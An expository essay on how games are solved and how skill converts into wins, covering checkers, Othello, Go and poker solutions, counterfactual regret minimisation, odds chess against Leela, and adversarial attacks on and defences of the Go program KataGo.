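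A player with a weak solution to a drawn game will never lose, but may fail to beat a bad opponent, because the solution need not cover the positions that follow a blunder. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes a grade between weak and strong, the semi-strong solution, which covers every position that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly. In Connect Four, this requires roughly 9,000 times fewer positions than a strong solution. Takizawa also computed a semi-strong solution for Othello on a 6 by 6 board. An attempt to list every reachable position on that board ran out of storage after 4 trillion positions.

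| Game | Size | Grade | Work | Remaining error or doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 positions | Weak (a draw) | 1989 to 2007, with a break | No known error |
| Othello | About 10^28 positions | Weak (a draw), claimed in 2023 | About 1,300 years for one processor core | No known independent replication |
| Chess endings, up to seven pieces | About 4 × 10^14 positions | Strong | A supercomputer project, finished in 2012 | No known error, but castling is left out |
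| Two-player limit hold'em | Over 10^14 decision points | Weak, nearly exact | 4,800 processors for 68 days | Under 0.001 big blinds a hand |

### Checkers and Othello

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. Using backward induction, they built a database with the result of all 39 trillion positions that have ten or fewer pieces, and compressed it into 237 gigabytes. They then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play needed for the proof reached the database. They had finished the eight-piece database in 1996, after seven years of work. When they restarted the project in 2001, newer computers did the same work in a month.

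The forward search covered about 10^14 positions, or one for every five million in the game. It could skip the rest because a strategy needs only one good move in each position, although it must cover every reply to that move. If two players move three times each and always have ten options, there are a million possible games, but a complete strategy for one player covers only the 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 games that the opponent's choices can produce. Alpha-beta search uses this fact by dropping a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move no better than one already examined. At best, it examines roughly the square root of the number of possible games.

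Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency, and independent work confirmed some of them. They argue that a single wrong result 40 moves into the game would be very unlikely to change the final answer. Their playing program, Chinook, was much stronger than any human by 1996, eleven years before the proof.

In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) claimed to have weakly solved the full 8 by 8 game, with the result also a draw. He listed nearly 3 million positions with 50 empty squares and used an existing program, Edax, to estimate their results. He then picked 2,587 whose estimates, if all correct, would prove the game a draw. To confirm these estimates, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which required Edax to search about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. At the search speed Takizawa gives, this would take one 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years.

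The Othello result has been checked less than the checkers proof. In March 2024, *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), an explainer in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, cautioned that the paper had been neither peer-reviewed nor replicated, and neither seems to have happened since. However, Takizawa published his code and raw results, and Delorme (2023), who wrote Edax, approved the changes to his program in a forum thread called *Othello is solved (weakly)*. Expert players had also long expected a draw. The claim is probably right, but it would be better if a second team repeated the calculation.

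### Chess endings and small Go boards

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, far too many for these methods. Backward induction has produced strong solutions only for endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Vladimir Makhnychev and Victor Zakharov completed the first full set of seven-piece tables in 2012 on a supercomputer at Moscow State University. In one of these endings, the winning side needs 549 moves to force mate.

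No human could find such a win, and it wouldn't count under tournament rules, because the opponent can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A solution applies only to the exact rules that the program used. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) shows this for Go on a 4 by 7 board. Earlier researchers had shown that Black wins all 28 points under a simplified rule about repeated positions. Under the written Chinese rules, which forbid repeating any earlier position, Black wins by only 12, and White can refute the line of play previously published as optimal.

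Their program solves 5 by 5 Go under this rule in 16 minutes on six processor threads. The previous best program took more than five hours, though on a slower computer. They also found the first values under the rule for 23 other boards, the largest with 30 points. The work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. They estimate that a 6 by 6 board, which has 36 points, would take at least 50 days on a machine with 192 threads. The standard board has 361 points.

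### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Backward induction doesn't work for poker, because a player can't tell what a hand is worth without knowing which cards the opponent would have bet with. The linear programs from the previous section can handle this, but those for a full poker game are too large to solve. Most large poker programs instead learn by playing against themselves, using counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007.

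The basic step is easiest to see in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player plays rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have tied and scored 0, and scissors would have won and scored 1. The player's regret for each move is the score it would have earned minus the actual score, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to its regret, which is 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors.

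If the opponent now plays rock, this mix averages 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Rock would have scored 0, paper 1 and scissors −1, so the new regrets are 1/3, 4/3 and −2/3. Adding them to the old ones gives totals of 1/3, 7/3 and 4/3, and the next mix is 1/12, 7/12 and 1/3. A move with a negative total gets probability zero, and if no total is positive, the player chooses each move with equal probability.

In poker, the program does this at every decision point. A decision point consists of everything the player can see, which is their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. The program starts with equal mixes everywhere and repeats these steps:

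1. For each option at each decision point, it calculates the average payoff from choosing that option and then following the current strategy.
2. It weights this payoff by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that point. It leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to get there, which is why the method is called "counterfactual".
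3. It subtracts the weighted payoff of the current mix to get the regret for each option, and adds this to a running total.
4. It sets the new mix at each decision point in proportion to the positive totals.

The program's final answer is the average of all the strategies it used along the way. The most recent strategy is less reliable, because it may keep changing as each side adapts to the other.

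The average works for the reason given in the learning proof of the minimax theorem. Suppose the first player averaged *u* over all rounds, and neither player could have gained more than 0.01 a round by using one fixed strategy throughout. Then the first player's average strategy guarantees at least *u* − 0.01, and the second player's average strategy holds the first player to at most *u* + 0.01. The value of the game is between these two numbers, so each average strategy has an exploitability of at most 0.02.

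The upper bound on the error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The method often does better than this in practice.

This guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games. The two drivers from the previous section each get 1 for driving on while the other stops, 0 for stopping and −10 for a crash. Suppose they take turns driving on. Each averages 0.5 and has no regret, since neither would have gained by always driving or always stopping. But each drives half the time, and if they did so independently, they would crash in a quarter of the rounds and average −2.25. The average strategies lose the coordination between the drivers and are far from an equilibrium.

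### Solving limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) trained a program called Cepheus to play it, using 4,800 processors for 68 days, or about 900 years of work for a single processor. A simple version of the calculation would have needed 262 tebibytes of storage, so they also had to compress the data heavily.

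They used a faster variant of the method, CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero. Under the original method, a move with a total of −50 has to make up all 50 points before the program tries it again. With CFR+, the program can try the move again as soon as that move does better than the current mix.

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, call the game "essentially weakly solved", and conclude that the dealer has a significant advantage. The players take turns as dealer, so the value of the game is 0 over the two seats. Against the best possible opponent, Cepheus would lose just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets at the start of a hand.)

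The word "essentially" is reasonable because nobody could detect so small an error by playing. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand typically varies by about 5 big blinds, so luck alone would shift the average by around 5/√61,000,000, or 0.0006 big blinds a hand. An edge of 0.001 big blinds a hand is less than twice that.

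### Games that are too large

Chess, full-size Go and poker with unrestricted bets are too large for any of these solutions. The usual choice is then to combine learning from self-play with search. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way in 2017:

1. A neural network takes a position and estimates who will win and which moves are promising.
2. The program searches ahead along the promising moves and uses the network's estimates where the search stops.
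3. It plays many games against itself, choosing its moves by this search.
4. It trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games, and then repeats the process.

This method does not prove that the program's play is optimal. The program visits only a tiny share of the positions, and its estimates may be badly wrong in positions that self-play rarely reaches, as later attacks on Go programs showed. The method does not limit how large these errors can be.

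Hidden information makes search harder. Suppose the first player in rock-paper-scissors has secretly chosen a move using the equal mix. Every reply then has an average payoff of 0, so a search that starts from this point scores always playing rock as highly as any other strategy. But a first player who knew the second would always play rock would always choose paper. A poker program therefore has to find a strategy for the rest of a hand that doesn't reward the opponent for having played differently earlier.

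Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, approximated a solution to two-player no-limit hold'em, a game with about 10^160 decision points. It first used counterfactual regret minimisation on a smaller game that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same. During play, it then solved the rest of each hand in more detail. In January 2017 it beat four professionals over 120,000 hands, by an average of about 0.15 big blinds a hand.

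In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. It also learned by self-play and searched during the game, but with six players these methods didn't guarantee a strategy close to an equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium strategy could have lost, as the three-player coin game showed. In the main test, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won about 0.05 big blinds a hand. This was about two standard errors above zero, which is good but not overwhelming evidence that the program was better than these players.

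Some later systems have recovered part of the guarantee. DeepMind's Student of Games, published in 2023, plays chess, Go, poker and the board game *Scotland Yard* with a single method. In two-player zero-sum games, its play approaches an equilibrium as its networks become more accurate and it searches for longer, but real networks don't become perfectly accurate. It is also weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go.

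### Judging a result

When someone claims to have solved a game, it helps to check which grade of solution they mean, which rules they used, and whether others can repeat the work. Kharma and Schintke point out that earlier researchers who solved empty Go boards didn't release their programs, so others had to trust the results. Kharma and Schintke released their own program and the command for every run, but checking their answers still means running the search again, because the program doesn't produce a proof that a separate program could verify.

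The best way to test an approximate strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is to calculate its exploitability. Once we fix the program's strategy, finding the best reply is a one-player problem. We work backwards from the end of the game. At each decision point, we use the program's strategy to calculate how likely the program is to hold each possible hand, given how it has bet, and pick the reply with the highest average payoff. Researchers can do this for all of limit hold'em, which is how they know the error of Cepheus.

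In larger games, researchers can only search for an opponent that beats the program, as Lanctot and colleagues did in rock-paper-scissors. The amount that opponent wins above the game's value is a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested leading no-limit poker programs against a simple opponent that estimates which cards the program holds and looks only a short way ahead. Some of the programs lost more to it than the average of 0.75 big blinds per hand they would have lost by always folding. That average comes from the compulsory bets, which are half a big blind in one seat and one big blind in the other. These programs had done well in competitions against other programs, so a good competition record is weak evidence that a strategy is close to an equilibrium.

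Exploitability can also make a strong program look worse than it is. Suppose a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, and chess is a draw with perfect play. If even one sequence of moves beats the program, an opponent who knows the sequence can repeat it and win every time. The program's exploitability is then at its maximum, even if no human ever finds the sequence. To predict the program's results against people, we also need to know how hard the sequence is to find.

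Games with three or more players generally have no single value to measure a program against. Researchers must instead rely on the program's record against particular opponents, which is weak evidence of how it would do against different ones, or against players who cooperate.

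## Measuring how far greater skill turns into wins

How often the better player wins depends on the game as well as the players. A chess champion beats a beginner nearly every time, but a tic-tac-toe champion can only draw with anyone who plays correctly. Three things can limit how much extra skill helps: chance, a bad starting position, and a ceiling above which better play makes no difference.

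### From ratings to results

Chess players measure skill with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is *D* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 14 | 52% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
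| 800 | 99% |

The formula can also convert a score into a rating. Someone who scores 75% against opponents with an average rating of 2000 has played like a person rated about 2190. Chess players call this number a performance rating.

A rating gap summarises results but doesn't show what caused them. A gap of 14 points could mean that two players are about equally skilled, or that one is far more skilled at a game that depends mostly on luck. The formula also assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so it fails when strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

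### Ceilings

In a two-player zero-sum game, extra skill wins nothing from an opponent who already plays perfectly, as anyone who knows tic-tac-toe does.

Chess probably has a ceiling too, though far above human level. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues had AlphaZero play itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. With more thinking time, it drew more often, and White's average score fell from 51.8% to 50.8%. We would expect this if perfect play leads to a draw, although it doesn't prove that it does.

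Wins have also become rare in many correspondence chess tournaments, where players have days for each move and can consult engines. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that draws now make up around 98% of games in many of these tournaments. Nickel organised a tournament to test a scoring system in which a win earns 5 points and a player who draws with more material gets 3 points to the opponent's 1. The limit on what greater skill can gain therefore depends partly on how the rules score a game. Where results are a matter of degree, as with profits, a better player may still gain after outright wins have become rare.

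Finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a computer tournament, seem to show the opposite trend. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in the 100-game final of 2018–19, but only 36 in the final of early 2026. Draws probably fell because the organisers now pick openings that favour one side. They do this because the engines became so hard to separate, as the African Chess Confederation explained in a report on an earlier final. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), which covers a final with 47% draws, notes that the engines had almost no freedom to choose their own openings.

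The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides. If the favoured side wins both games, each engine gets one point, and the pair gives no information about which engine is better. So a low draw rate in these finals doesn't mean that the better engine usually wins. In 2026 the engine Stockfish won 41 games and lost 23, for a score of 59 to 41. The Elo formula converts that into a rating gap of about 63 points.

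### Chance

Suppose a poker player wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands, which is roughly how far a typical result falls from the average. Over *n* blocks of 100 hands, expected winnings grow in proportion to *n*, but the typical swing due to luck grows only with √*n*.

The average result per block therefore has a standard error of 100/√*n*. The player's edge reaches two standard errors when 5 = 2 × 100/√*n*, so √*n* = 40 and *n* = 1,600. That is 160,000 hands, which take 800 hours to play at 200 hands an hour.

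| Hands | Expected winnings (big blinds) | Standard deviation | Chance that the better player is ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 100 | about 52% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 316 | about 56% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | about 69% |
| 160,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | about 98% |

The number of hands needed to detect an edge is inversely proportional to the square of the edge. Libratus beat its human opponents by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands. With the same standard deviation, an edge of that size reaches two standard errors after about 18,000 hands.

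Repetition can turn a small edge into near-certain victory, but a contest that happens only once doesn't allow this. The number of decisions within a contest also matters. Chess has no dice rolls and a game lasts for dozens of moves, so small differences in the quality of each move can add up. Someone who claims that the better player must win a war should be able to say how many chances the war would offer to use that skill, and how much luck would be involved in each.

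### Starting a piece down

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, so the results can measure how large a material disadvantage skill can overcome. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a blog post by titotal, describes a small 2023 experiment testing the idea, common in debates about AI, that a superior intelligence would win despite having far fewer resources. The blogger, an amateur rated about 1100, played against Stockfish 14, whose estimated rating is 3549. For a normal game, the Elo formula gives the amateur an expected score of about 1 in 1.3 million.

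Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, it won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won almost every game, and titotal, the amateur playing against it, needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. Without a knight, it won every game.

The amateur aimed to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material to the engine's 30, or 30% more. After both sides have exchanged all their knights and bishops, the human has 27 points to 18, or 50% more, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. Removing one of Stockfish's rooks helped the amateur less than removing both its bishops, because the human's extra rook usually stays in a corner until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

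A handicap is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. The blog post quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster). He put it at about 600 points for the students he played, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose a piece by accident anyway.

### Playing for mistakes

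These results depend on the program as well as the handicap. Stockfish chooses moves by how well they do against the best replies, and this method works poorly when every move loses to them.

Suppose a chess program is a rook down against a human and can choose between two moves. After the quiet move, almost any sensible reply keeps the human winning. After the risky move, only one reply wins, but it wins quickly. A program that assumes perfect replies chooses the quiet move because it delays the loss. But if people find the winning reply only 40% of the time, the risky move avoids the loss the other 60% of the time.

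The risky move is a best response to a fallible opponent. In a lost position, the safe strategy guarantees only a loss, so the program gives up almost nothing by making the risky move instead.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method, has a setting called contempt. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes how the setting adjusts the engine's estimates of winning, drawing and losing for the rating gap between the players. Contempt alone wasn't enough for Leela to beat the strong grandmaster David Navara at knight odds, where the engine starts without one of its knights. Navara won their March 2024 match with six wins, two losses and two draws.

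The developers then trained a network specifically for odds games, using games at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). In December 2024 the new version played Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara, and won six games, drew seven and lost one. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the scores against both players. By the Elo formula, Leela's performance had improved by about 280 points, but this is a rough estimate from 24 games against two people.

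Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, isolated the effect of assuming perfect replies. He had Leela play at queen odds against a fixed opponent, and varied how many positions it searched before each move:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computation eventually made the results worse. The longer the program searched, the better the replies it found for its opponent, so it rejected traps that would have worked in practice. After a fixed number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, search-contempt stops updating how often it expects each reply. Further searching then improves the program's own moves without making the simulated opponent stronger. Joshi reports that this added about 150 rating points against people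 online.

Leela's resulting style looks strange. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, although this makes its position objectively worse, and choosing pawn structures few people have experience with. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, keeping up the tension matters much more than finding the best move, and that Leela often has to sacrifice another pawn or two to create winning chances.

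### Rook odds and thinking time

Leela's developers limit how many positions it searches per move, so it moves quickly even in slow games. Extra time therefore mostly helps the human, and results differ greatly between blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes in total, and classical games, which last for hours.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the strictest classical test, played on 29 November 2025. The human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and prizes gave them a reason to try hard. Leela ran on home computers, played up to 12 games at once on one of them, and moved at blitz speed. In the 31 games at rook odds, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Its performance rating was 2321, above the 2300 needed to become a FIDE Master.

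Leela also did well at blitz against much stronger players. In rook-odds games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it also beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, by 9.5 to 4.5.

| Missing piece | Human opponent | Time limit | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
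| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | Navara, 2024 (before special training) | Fast | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Knight | Liang, 2024 | Fast | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Knight | Benjamin, 2025 | Classical | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | Mostly blitz | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, 2025 | Classical | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, won his classical match against Leela at knight odds in January 2025 (Kaufman, quoted in Blass 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). About a day after the match ended, Kaufman reported in the same forum thread that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, had lost to Leela 8.5 to 0.5 in blitz at the same odds. Benjamin's rating was well below Caruana's, so the extra thinking time made a large difference, although the developers had also increased Leela's search limit after the first day of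 Benjamin's match.

Games from Jerusalem suggest why time helps. Leela won by creating complicated positions, and masters can usually find the right moves in them if they have long enough. But to win, they had to find nearly all of them. Nobody who scored below 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure won a rook-odds game, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close, and then usually won through the opponent's smaller mistakes.

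The two performance ratings differ by about 600 points, which Leela Chess Zero's developers interpret as the effect of thinking time on the humans. This figure is uncertain because different people played in the two sets of games. Many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers or in their early twenties, and probably stronger than their ratings indicated. The developers' rule of thumb from 2023 is 50 points per doubling of thinking time. A 60-move game at the Jerusalem limit gives a player about 24 times as long as three-minute blitz with two extra seconds per move, so that rule predicts a gap of only about 230 points.

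Even one extra second per move can matter. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could score more than half over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. With three minutes each and no extra time, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so he added one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize, with a score of 20 to 14. The next best result was 25 to 32. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) explains that people took more than 70 moves on average to beat the program, so the extra second per move added over a minute to their original three. Practice also helped. Xiong lost more than he won on his first day, and said that earlier games against Leela at full queen odds had been useful.

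The online results probably make Leela look somewhat better than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or switch to harder odds, while those who keep losing carry on. People may also copy Leela's pace and move too fast. The Jerusalem games avoid most of these problems. After those games, the developers estimated that a fair classical match would be against a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. The developers expect faster progress in odds chess than in normal chess. That seems plausible, because a program that starts a rook down gains from human mistakes, and many remain to be found.

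### A move that the other side lacks

Greater ability can also give a player new options. Lohn (2026), in *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, studies a game in which only one player, the holder, can play dynamite, which beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. The holder no longer needs paper, because dynamite does at least as well against every move. The holder's payoffs are:

| | Opponent plays scissors | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper |
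| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holder plays scissors | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Holder plays rock | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Holder plays dynamite | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Let *s*, *r* and *d* be the probabilities with which the holder plays scissors, rock and dynamite. To find the guaranteed strategy, we look for a mix that earns the same average, *v*, whatever the opponent plays:

- *r* − *d* = *v* (if the opponent plays scissors)
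- *d* − *s* = *v* (if the opponent plays rock)
- *s* − *r* + *d* = *v* (if the opponent plays paper)

The first two equations give *r* = *d* + *v* and *s* = *d* − *v*. Substituting these into the third gives *d* = 3*v*, so *r* = 4*v* and *s* = 2*v*. The probabilities sum to 1, so *v* = 1/9. The holder should play rock 4/9 of the time, dynamite 3/9 and scissors 2/9. The same method gives the opponent scissors 4/9, paper 3/9 and rock 2/9, which holds the holder to 1/9. (Lohn's table appears to swap the opponent's rock and paper. Against that mix, the holder could earn 2/9 by always playing rock.)

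If we count a draw as half a win, an average of 1/9 a round means that the holder's chance of winning rises from 50% to only 55.6%, equivalent to about 39 Elo points. The holder plays dynamite only a third of the time. Much of its benefit is indirect, because the opponent has to play scissors more often to guard against dynamite, and rock beats scissors.

The gain can be even smaller in games with more moves. In one of Lohn's examples, each side has seven moves, and dynamite beats three of the opponent's, loses to one and draws with the rest. The player with dynamite then has about a 51.4% chance of winning. If the opponent gets a weaker dynamite that beats only the right two moves, the opponent becomes the favourite.

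These gains are small because of several assumptions. One is that the opponent knows about dynamite and has already adjusted to it. A surprised opponent who still played each move a third of the time would lose an average of 1/3 per round to a holder who always played dynamite, and the holder's chance of winning would rise to 66.7%. The opponent is also assumed to have a counter from the start and to be able to use it without limit or penalty. If dynamite beat all three moves, the holder could win every round by playing it.

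The 55.6% also applies to a single round. Over 1,000 rounds, the holder would expect to finish about 111 points ahead, with a standard deviation of about 28, and would almost certainly win the match. In the model, each round leaves both players as strong as before, but in a war or a business rivalry, the winner of an early round may take resources that the loser needed for the next one, so a small edge could become decisive sooner. The holder also gets only one new move in the model, whereas a rival that kept inventing new moves faster than its opponent could find counters would benefit from surprise repeatedly.

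## Looking for weaknesses in a stronger player

A player with a very high rating can still lose badly to one particular opponent. The rating averages over the opponents the player has met, who may not include the one best suited to beat that player. Exploitability depends only on how the player does against that opponent.

Suppose three programs, A, B and C, each score 99% against the best humans. A scores 70% against B, B scores 70% against C, and C scores 70% against A. Under the Elo formula, a 70% score corresponds to a rating gap of 147 points. The first two results would therefore put A 294 points above C, with an expected score of 84% against it, but A scores only 30%.

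No three ratings can fit these results, because A would have to be above B, B above C, and C above A. If the programs all play each other equally often, they end up with the same rating, about 800 points above the best humans. That rating correctly predicts their results against humans, but it wrongly predicts an even match between any two of the programs. Game theorists call circular results like these non-transitive.

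*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) gives an example from the card game *Legends of Code and Magic*. Programs that were closely matched head to head were 28 points apart when each faced a learning program trained to beat it. The experiment used one training run per program, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board wins. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learns by self-play, much like AlphaZero, and is far stronger than any human in normal play.

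Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs specifically to beat it:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo and had an attacker, which started with a random neural network, play against it repeatedly.
2. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't simply learn to imitate KataGo.
3. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required being able to run the network, but not to see inside it.
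4. The attacker first faced an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked mainly when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

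They repeated the training against the patched program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and got a very different attacker. It places a small group of stones, lets KataGo form a ring around them, then surrounds and captures the ring. Even a human beginner might see the danger in time. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

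The attacker searched 600 positions per move, and its results against KataGo without the patch were:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching more positions helped KataGo, but searching ten million takes over an hour per move even on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues also returned KataGo to five positions where it had gone wrong and let it search a billion positions from each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

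The attacker is bad at Go. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. So ordinary amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

People can also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the same server. That bot was a version of KataGo that the team had not trained against. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

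Beating KataGo at ordinary Go is much harder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match he said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Pelrine is much weaker than Shin, and he could give KataGo nine stones only because he knew what to aim for. However, the two men faced different versions of KataGo, and later versions are harder to attack.

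### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that a network from May 2023 beat that attacker in 94% of games, even without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against such networks, it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

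*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks from this programme and two other defences. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

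| Defence | Positions searched per move | Best new attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table captured a ring of stones, with variations that look minor to a human. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack on KataGo's December 2023 network, which made the network give away two stones when the rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, enough to play well above human level, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

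The defences made attacks harder. A new attacker trained from an early starting point against the nine-round program won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The original attacker had won 97% against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so faster ways of generating attacks might eventually make a full defence practical.

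KataGo's developer had suggested that its network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. The vision transformer does not have that limitation but had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters such rings, and its opponent misjudges them in the same way. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but they did not test this.

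The peer-reviewed version that Tseng and colleagues published in April 2025 reaches the same conclusion, and nobody seems to have published a Go program since then that withstands newly trained attackers. But all of these experiments give the attacker a large advantage, because the defender stays fixed while the attacker trains against it, sometimes for hundreds of millions of steps. A program that kept learning from its losses would be harder to exploit.

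### The spinning top

The KataGo results are surprising partly because of an influential account of how cycles depend on skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game's strategies arranged vertically by strength, with the width at each height showing how many of them beat each other in cycles. They argue that in games people enjoy playing, the shape is a spinning top, widest at middling skill and narrowing towards perfect play at the top and deliberate losing at the bottom.

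Very long cycles provably exist. Suppose we number a set of strategies and write any table we like of which one beats which, including one long cycle. Each strategy uses its first moves to spell out its own number and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both then look up the result in the table, and the one listed as the loser loses on purpose. This works as long as either side can still win after the numbers have been exchanged.

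In Go, each player can spend the opening filling 180 points on their own half of the board. The order of these moves can carry at least 1,000 bits of information, so the players can use it to signal which strategies they are following, and the one whose strategy is meant to lose can then resign. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Even in tic-tac-toe, 47 strategies can be designed to match any table of who beats whom. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so Czarnecki and colleagues place these strategies in the wide middle of the spinning top.

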